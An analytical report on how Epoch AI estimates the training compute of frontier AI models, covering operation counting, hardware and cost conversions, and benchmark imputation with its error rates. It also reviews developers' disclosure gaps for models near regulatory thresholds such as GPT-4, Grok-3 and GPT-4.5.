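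This match proves very little because the calculation is circular. Developers normally calculate utilization by multiplying the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. Epoch multiplied the result by the same peak speed and by a duration derived from the token count. The peak speed and the time cancel, leaving operations per token multiplied by tokens, which is the same as counting operations. An independent test needs chip-hours from the developer's records and a utilization figure that isn't derived from the operation count.

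Llama 3-70B comes closer to such a test, and the two methods disagree:

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counting | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 6.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 teraFLOP/s × 0.43 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Geometric mean (Epoch's entry) | √(6.3 × 10^24 × 9.8 × 10^24) | 7.9 × 10^24 |

Meta reported the 6.4 million H100-hours, but the 43% utilization is Epoch's guess. Llama 3.1-405B had reached 38–41%, and Epoch's staff reasoned that a smaller model should do at least slightly better because it fits on one server instead of two.

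### What the average hides

A geometric mean is a sensible way to combine two estimates whose errors multiply, provided that they are independent and about equally reliable. For Llama 3-70B, the operation count is more reliable, because Meta published both the parameter and token counts, and the operations that 6ND leaves out came to at most 13% for the larger Llama 3.1-405B. The hardware estimate is 56% higher, and most of that gap must come from the hardware side. If the operation count is right, Meta's chips averaged 28% of their peak over the reported hours, which is low but believable, especially if the hours include restarts or work after pre-training. The average of the two estimates is therefore probably about 25% too high, and using it goes against Epoch's own preference for operation counting.

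Epoch AI has not used the average consistently either. When it tested its benchmark-based estimates, it treated 6.3 × 10^24 as the true compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its table of benchmark results also gives 6.3 × 10^24 for Hermes 2 Theta, which Nous Research built on Llama 3-70B, but lists Llama 3-70B itself at 7.9 × 10^24. A model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, so the total for Hermes cannot be lower than the total for Llama 3-70B.

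The single figure also does not show that one of the estimates was close to the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The hardware estimate would have passed the threshold with 44% utilization instead of 43%, while operation counting puts the same model 37% below it. Checking whether a model exceeds a threshold therefore requires reading the notes as well as the compute column.

### GPT-4: leaked chip counts

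OpenAI published none of the inputs for GPT-4. Epoch bases its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on secondhand reports of the hardware (25,000 A100s) and the approximate training time. At peak speed, these chips perform 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second in total, so they would need 31 days to perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about three months at a utilization of one third.

Epoch labels the entry Speculative and gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a more than fivefold range. An error in the reported number of chips would change the estimate proportionally, and no parameter or token count has been published to check the estimate against.

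### Mistral Large: from euros to FLOP

For Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral AI released in February 2024, Epoch didn't have a chip count. It had a press report that training cost less than 20 million euros. The AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque suggested on X that the company might have rented H100s from the cloud provider Scaleway at €1.90 an hour. Epoch adopted that price and assumed 30% utilization:

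1. €20 million ÷ €1.90 per hour = 10.5 million H100-hours
2. 10.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 teraFLOP/s × 0.3 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Each step could be wrong, and the errors could raise or lower the estimate. "Less than 20 million" is an upper limit, though Epoch briefly questions in its note whether it means approximately 20 million. If Mistral spent less than about €17.8 million, the estimate falls below 10^25 FLOP. A lower rental price would raise the estimate, because the same money would buy more hours. Cottier and colleagues requested quotes from cloud providers and found that actual prices can be well below the listed ones. At €1.50 an hour, the estimate would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

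The estimate also depends on whether the 20 million covered only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. If the 20 million also covered experiments and failed attempts, the final run may have used only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The entry could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

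Converting cost to compute is even harder when the developer owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as costs based on the hardware's purchase price and depreciation. Dividing an owner's internal cost by a rental price could therefore underestimate chip-hours by about half. Vague cost statements add further uncertainty. For example, Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

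### Grok-2 and Grok-3: statements of relative scale

xAI gave no compute totals for Grok-2 or Grok-3, but it did compare them with each other and with GPT-4. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch relied on xAI's statements that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much as Grok-2. It combined these with the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The resulting entries are 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, a ratio of nearly 16.

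xAI's other statements suggest a smaller ratio. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI researchers put it at 10 to 15 during the launch. Before that, Elon Musk had announced that pre-training was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. The company's own announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models" without naming any. The choice of statement changes the estimate by a factor of two:

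| Basis for Grok-3 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Epoch's entry | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 15 times Grok-2 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 10 times Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 10 times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

One outside analyst settled on about 3 × 10^26, for two reasons. First, Musk's figure of 15 may have been a ratio of chips, because he gave it while also saying that xAI had trained Grok-2 on fewer than 8,000 GPUs, whereas a colleague's figure of 10 may have referred to compute. Second, the first 100,000 chips were ready in early September 2024 and pre-training was over by January, which left ample time for three months of training at 40% utilization. xAI later doubled the cluster, but too late for the additional chips to contribute much.

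The argument about chips is shaky because Musk had earlier said that Grok-2 took around 20,000 H100s (TweakTown, *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*), which would make the ratio of chips only 5. The timing argument is better. The whole cluster would have had to run for 136 days to reach 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Starting in early September, it would have finished in mid-January, with almost no allowance for delays. Higher utilization or some 8-bit training would shorten this, but xAI disclosed neither.

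The two figures may also cover different phases of training. Musk's factor of 10 was for pre-training, while Epoch's definition of training compute includes later phases, and xAI says it refined Grok-3's reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning. The factor could therefore be 10 for pre-training and 15 in total, although xAI has not said that it meant this. On the public evidence, 3 × 10^26 seems at least as likely as Epoch's figure, so the entry's "Confident" label is surprising.

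When Epoch estimates a model's compute by comparing it with other models, errors in their estimates also carry over. Its figure for Grok-2 depends partly on GPT-4, whose figure comes from leaks, and partly on Grok-3, whose figure depends on Grok-2. Epoch then used what it knew about Grok-3 to estimate Grok 4's compute, and it describes the xAI statements behind that estimate as "often vague".

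## Estimating compute from benchmark scores

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published test scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2024, but no parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours. Benchmark imputation infers training compute from such scores. If a model scores about as well as others trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it probably took a similar amount.

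The method only works if scores rise predictably with compute. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an Epoch study, examined 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with training compute spanning a factor of about 100,000. Overall performance on two large test collections, BIG-Bench and MMLU, followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve. The relationship is closest within one model family, but Epoch AI still finds a weaker correlation across models with different designs, data and training methods.

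### From a score to a compute figure

For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI followed five steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the models to be estimated.
2. Drop the known models that are less compute-efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning those that score below a curve fitted to the Llama 3 models alone.
3. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of score against training compute to the models that remain.
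4. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
5. Take the median of the results across all available benchmarks.

A standard form of the sigmoid is:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at the curve's midpoint, and k sets its steepness. Step 4 solves this equation for x:

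x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, gives a rough idea of how this works. In tests that Epoch AI ran itself, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 51%. GPT-4o scored 49%, and two points correspond to a factor of 10^(2/12), or 1.5, which puts GPT-4o at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same sum for the other two models gives:

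| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Rough estimate from this score alone (FLOP) | Epoch's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 45% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The rough estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of Epoch's, although they use only one benchmark and a straight line. This agreement depends partly on using Llama as the comparison. Nemotron-4 340B was trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scored only 42%, so using it instead would raise the estimate for GPT-4o to 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

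Step 2 is meant to remove models like Nemotron. A line drawn between Llama 3-70B, which scored 38%, and Llama 3.1-405B reaches 42% at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Nemotron used about 60% more compute than a Llama 3 model would have needed for the same score. The filter also reduces the error from models whose "known" compute is doubtful. Epoch's documentation gives Mistral Large as an example of a model with known compute, although that figure comes from a press report about cost. Mistral Large falls below the Llama line on GPQA Diamond, so the filter would remove it, at least on that benchmark.

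The filter leaves plenty of variation at the other end. DeepSeek-V2 also scored 42%, with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth of Nemotron's compute.

Scores give the least precise estimates of compute near the top and bottom of the curve. On a test with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the curve is 36% as steep at a score of 90% as at 50%. If scores near 50% rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a two-point error in the score changes the estimate by a factor of 1.5 there, but by a factor of 2.9 at 90%. Very low scores may also reflect formatting errors rather than ability. Yi-1.5-34B got 6% on GPQA Diamond, far worse than guessing, and Epoch attributes such results to models answering in the wrong format.

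Different benchmarks can also give different compute estimates for the same model. GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper version of GPT-4o, scored nine points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which suggests five to six times less compute. On the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, both models scored 48%, which suggests no difference. Taking the median stops one odd benchmark from deciding the result. It doesn't correct an error that affects every benchmark in the same direction, such as when a developer finds better training data that raises all of its model's scores.

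### Adding evidence about hardware

When Epoch knows something about a developer's computing resources, it combines that information with benchmark scores. The main example is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of December 2023. According to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch's estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP combines benchmark results with "guesstimates about the hardware setup", and the model's entry lists 57,000 TPU v4 chips. A TPU v4 has a 16-bit peak of 275 teraFLOP/s, so at 40% utilization those chips would need about 92 days to reach the total. That is a plausible length for a training run, but Google has not published the actual length.

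Combining the estimate from benchmark scores with the estimate from chip count is sensible because they have different sources of error. An unusually efficient training method distorts only the estimate from scores, while a wrong guess at utilization distorts only the estimate from chip count. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, however, both inputs are weak, and the round result shouldn't be taken as a sign that the estimate is reliable.

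Epoch estimated that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on its MMLU score, evidence about the training cluster, and the likely increase in compute over the first Mistral Large. Mistral AI disclosed that the model has 123 billion parameters. If it uses all of them for every token, the estimate implies 29 trillion training tokens. Llama 3.1-405B, released the same week, used 15.6 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released two months later, used 18 trillion. At 18 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 2 would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch's figure looks high.

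The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet agrees better with other evidence. From benchmark scores, Epoch estimates that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $51 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". This is a loose check, since "a few" could mean $20 million or $80 million, but it is one of very few available for a closed model.

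### The leave-one-out test

To measure how accurate the method is, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and estimated those models' compute as if it were unknown. It left out one model in each of four tests and the whole Llama 3 family in a fifth.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
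| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

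Epoch reports a mean error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2. These factors measure the size of the error, whether the estimate is too high or too low. An error of up to a factor of 5.0 would put GPT-4o's training compute anywhere from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

The error rate is based on only seven estimates, covering six models from three developers (Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Five of the seven are too high. One more estimate as far off as the one for DeepSeek-V2 would raise the average error from 2.2 to 2.5.

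A more serious problem is that all six test models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, while the method is meant for closed models. This is hard to avoid, because a model can serve as a test only if its compute is known. Closed developers may have better data and training methods than they publish, and Epoch thought that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more compute-efficient than Llama 3. The method overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, which was unusually efficient for its time. If Epoch's figure for GPT-4o is too high by the same factor, GPT-4o's training compute was 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold.

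The figure for GPT-4o could also be too low, because OpenAI trained it on text, images and audio together, and the compute used for training on audio does little to raise scores on written tests.

Epoch's staff seem to think an overestimate is more likely. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). The geometric midpoint of that range is 2.2 × 10^25, about 40% below the figure in the database. Anyone who uses the database figure without reading its notes will miss this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds, uses the database figure for GPT-4o as the training compute of its largest 2024 model.

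Dividing the estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by the average error factor of 2.2 gives 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the score-based estimates can't show that either model passed 10^25. Epoch adds that Claude 3 Opus is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", which is further evidence that it did, although GPT-4's own figure is based on leaks.

### Newer models and reasoning models

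Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. A year later, DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher with a twentieth of the compute. For this reason, Epoch did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than most of the models in the exercise. It recorded only that the model's training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, given its scores and Google's resources.

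Scores can improve a great deal between versions of a model that share a name. Google's February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on GPQA Diamond, and the September version scored 58%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would imply that the September version used twelve times as much. Google much more likely improved the later training phases, which use little compute compared with pre-training. An estimate for "Gemini 1.5 Pro" therefore depends heavily on which version's scores it uses.

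Epoch excludes reasoning models because they write out a long chain of working before they answer, so their scores also depend on the compute used to answer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, 21 points above GPT-4o. Extending the trend would put its training compute at 56 times GPT-4o's, or 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times the largest training run known to Epoch. Yet in its spending analysis, Epoch assumed that OpenAI had built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that the extra training added only 1% to 30% to the base model's compute.

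Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Since leading developers adopted these techniques, Epoch has applied benchmark imputation to few new models. All the models on its list with imputed figures date from between November 2023 and February 2025.

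Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch only compares them with each other. Meta trained its Movie Gen video model with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies have ample hardware, so Epoch judges that both models used more than 10^25 FLOP. This evidence is too weak to support a more specific estimate, and Epoch doesn't give one.

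### Why imputed figures cannot show how scores depend on compute

Epoch AI reads imputed compute figures off a curve of benchmark score against compute. If these figures were included in a plot of score against compute, they would fall close to that curve whatever the models' true compute was, making the trend look tighter than it is. Epoch therefore tells users to exclude imputed figures from any analysis of how scores relate to compute, and users can easily filter them out with the database's estimation method field. Epoch also leaves them out of its own table of benchmark results, where the compute column is blank for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

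*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. The scale avoids part of the problem because it does not assume any relationship between training compute and performance. Researchers can compare scores on this scale with training compute, provided the compute figures come from operation counting or hardware.

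### GPT-4.5: two estimates from the same institute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and disclosed almost nothing about its training. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That list dates from mid-2025, and Epoch updates its main database separately, so the current database entry may differ.

Epoch's spending analysis leads to a much higher figure. It contains low and high estimates, at the 10th and 90th percentiles, for the number of H100 chips (40,000 and 100,000) and the length of the training run (90 and 165 days). Epoch AI used these to calculate the cost of the run and did not convert them to FLOP, but the conversion is simple. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 35%:

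- Low: 40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.35 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP
- High: 100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.35 = 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The chip count and the duration are unlikely to both be at their low ends or both at their high ends. If they vary independently, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile narrows to about 1.3 × 10^26 to 4.0 × 10^26, with a midpoint of 2.3 × 10^26, which is 3.6 times the figure from benchmark scores. The hardware estimate would match the benchmark figure of 6.4 × 10^25 only if utilization were 21% with the smallest cluster and shortest run, or about 10% at the midpoint.

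The hardware evidence is stronger. It draws on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate of the site. Epoch says it estimated the cost from the cluster and duration because it had more evidence about them than about GPT-4.5's training compute in FLOP. However, Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster". If OpenAI also used chips at other sites, a count based on Goodyear could be too low. Training across several clusters could also reduce utilization, which would lower the estimate.

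Other clues favour the higher figure:

- **Price.** Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which probably reflects its size. By Epoch's imputed figures, GPT-4.5 took only 1.7 times GPT-4o's compute.
- **OpenAI's description.** *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests a possible tenfold increase in compute, based on a remark by OpenAI that each new order of magnitude brings new capabilities. Ten times GPT-4's estimated compute would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
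- **Cost.** In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $100 million. This clue adds little, though, because Epoch may have derived the cost from the same cluster estimate.

It is less clear why the benchmark scores led to such a low estimate. Algorithmic progress should have made the estimate too high, which is why Epoch rejected imputation for Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in the same month as GPT-4.5. Extrapolation is one likely cause. The largest model in the leave-one-out test was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so there was little data to determine the shape of the curve beyond that point, and GPT-4.5 scored close to the maximum on some older benchmarks.

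The choice of comparison models may matter even more. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a trend to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. Using that trend to estimate compute from GPT-4.5's scores would therefore give at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times Epoch's figure. Epoch's data included models that need less compute than Llama 3 to reach a given score, which lowers the estimate for GPT-4.5.

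GPT-4.5 may also have been less efficient than its smaller rivals, because so much of its performance came from pre-training while competitors were improving the later phases of training. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Estimating compute from coding tests alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

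On present evidence, about 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a better estimate for GPT-4.5 than 6.4 × 10^25. The gap is within the error of up to a factor of 5.0 that Epoch found in its own test, so the case doesn't discredit the method. But the choice of estimate would affect how a regulator classifies the model, because both figures exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold and only the higher one exceeds 10^26, which some rules have also used.

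## What developers disclose and where estimates are missing

OpenAI published no parameter count, token count or chip-hours for GPT-4.5, which is why two estimates of its training compute could differ so much. The company used to publish more, and described GPT-3 in a full research paper in 2020. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the architecture, parameter count, hardware and training compute, and its newer models come with a mix of system cards (summaries of safety tests), launch posts and web pages.

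### What open-weight and closed developers publish

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. Many developers of such models also publish the number of training tokens, and these two numbers are enough to estimate compute by operation counting. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's servers, usually publish neither number.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute:

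| Company and model | Weights | Data size disclosed | Compute indicators met | Compute of final run disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Yes | 44% | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Yes | 22% | No |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | No | 22% | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Yes | 11% | No |
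| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | No | 11% | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | No | 11% | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | No | 11% | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | No | 0% | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | No | 0% | No |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | No | 0% | No |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | No | 0% | No |

A developer can score low on compute disclosure and still publish enough for an estimate. Alibaba met only one of the nine compute indicators, but it published Qwen 3's parameter and training token counts, so anyone can estimate the model's training compute from their product. This method can't be used for Gemini 2.5 or o3 because Google and OpenAI published neither count.

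Information about chips is patchy even for open models. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They found no sign of which chips were used for training for at least 40% of these models. They also note that Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its notable set. Some of those entries are inferences, so developers themselves reported the hardware for an even smaller share. Developers' disclosures can also be too vague to use. Epoch AI gives the examples of "months" of training time and "trillions" of data points.

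Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see compute as a competitive advantage. IBM still met every indicator on data and compute, so neither concern makes disclosure impossible.

### Disclosure since 2022

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) classified 754 notable models from Epoch's database by whether an outsider could work out their environmental impact. Openness rose from 2019 to 2022 and then fell, and by early 2025 the developers of most new notable models disclosed nothing usable. These classifications are only a rough guide to whether compute can be estimated, because a model counted as partly open if its developer released the weights, even without a token count. The low rate of openness for 2010–2018 (17%) also doesn't mean that compute was hard to estimate then,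 since many papers of the time gave the amount of data and the number of passes through it.

The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stricter indicators explain part of the fall, but some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 flagship and gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

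Disclosure shows little sign of recovery in 2026. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Compute and energy were the worst-documented area, with an average score of 11.5%.

### The largest models are the worst documented

Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most compute are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. The same pattern appears in the list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. Sorting the list by the evidence behind each figure gives:

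| Basis of the figure | Models | Largest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |
| Parameters and training data | 7 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| Hardware, cost or statements of relative scale | 6 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Comparison with the developer's other models | 2 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
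| No figure | 8 | |

Only eight of the 33 models have a reported total or an operation count, and one of those eight is Doubao-pro, whose inputs came from rumours. Two of the ten largest figures are based on published parameter and token counts, and both are for Meta models.

Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is based on little evidence. Epoch starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, partly because of its benchmark scores. It then assumes that Anthropic scaled up from there to Claude Sonnet 4, and again to the larger Opus 4, which "probably" took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch lists Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50% above that range's geometric midpoint of 10^26.

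The eight models without a figure include OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three video models. Epoch included them because of their quality and their developers' resources. Elsewhere, it lists o3 among models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would put o3 below about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch also found 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they used more.

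Small models are often missing because they don't meet Epoch AI's notability criteria. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 met the criteria. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, 44 (63%) had a known compute figure. Epoch argues that the missing ones make little difference to its forecast of how many models will pass a threshold. Including them would raise the number of notable models it projects for 2030 from 140 to 155, a much smaller difference than the one between its conservative and aggressive scenarios. That may be right for a count, but it is a worse assumption for the trend in the largest training runs, where a single missing model can change the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a well-documented open model from 2026, took about 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, a fiftieth of Epoch's figure for Grok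 4. A trend fitted only to models like it would track open developers' compute and give little information about the frontier.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

Even if a developer discloses a model's parameter count and number of pre-training tokens, that is no longer enough to estimate its total training compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training made an estimate only about 1% too low. From about September 2024, developers began to scale up reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for reinforcement learning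 tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months.

Operation counting extends to reinforcement learning easily enough on paper. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, while learning from it takes the usual six FLOP per parameter:

C = (2 × N × G) + (6 × N × T)

Here N is the number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens the model writes, and T is the number it then trains on. If the model trains once on every token it writes, the total is eight FLOP per active parameter per token. But outsiders can learn only N from the weights. G can be much larger than T if the developer discards most attempts, and the formula omits the compute used by any model that grades them.

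The hardware method is also less reliable for reinforcement learning, because utilization drops. The model writes its answers one token at a time, so the chips spend a larger share of their time fetching parameters from memory than in pre-training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of those two ranges are about 10% and 3%, so compute estimates from the same chip-hours would differ by a factor of about three.

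DeepSeek-R1 is one of the better-documented reasoning models, but its training compute is still hard to estimate. DeepSeek disclosed the chips and duration of R1's final training run, but converting them into FLOP requires a figure for hardware utilization during reinforcement learning, which is the least certain input. R1 also started from DeepSeek-V3. Epoch's definition of training compute adds V3's compute to R1's total, while Epoch's forecast of model counts treats the two as one training run.

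Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, makes the total harder to define. If a large model writes the training data for a model a tenth of its size, generating the data takes over three times as much compute as one pass of training on it. This is because generating each token takes two FLOP per parameter of the large model, while training on it takes six per parameter of the small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should also include the compute used to train the large model, but leaves the question open. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as research spending, outside the final run.

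Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers, raises the same problem between companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even if each exchange had 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 65 billion, less than 1% of the text used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Training on these exchanges would barely change MiniMax's compute total, though its model would gain some of the capability that Anthropic spent much more to develop. Epoch's definition includes the compute for a pretrained model used as a starting point or component. A teacher model is neither, so its compute isn't counted, and a heavily distilled model can be more capable than its compute figure suggests.

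Developers seldom say whether they used a larger teacher model. One exception is Dario Amodei, who wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or ...".

### GPT-5

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier numbered GPT model took more than the one before it. It argues that reasoning techniques save so much pre-training that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller model. OpenAI could also have applied those techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have required more experiments, data and time than competition allowed.

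The argument is plausible, but how much less compute GPT-5 took depends on a number OpenAI hasn't published, the amount of reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4o's scale:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 200% | 9.0 × 10^25 |

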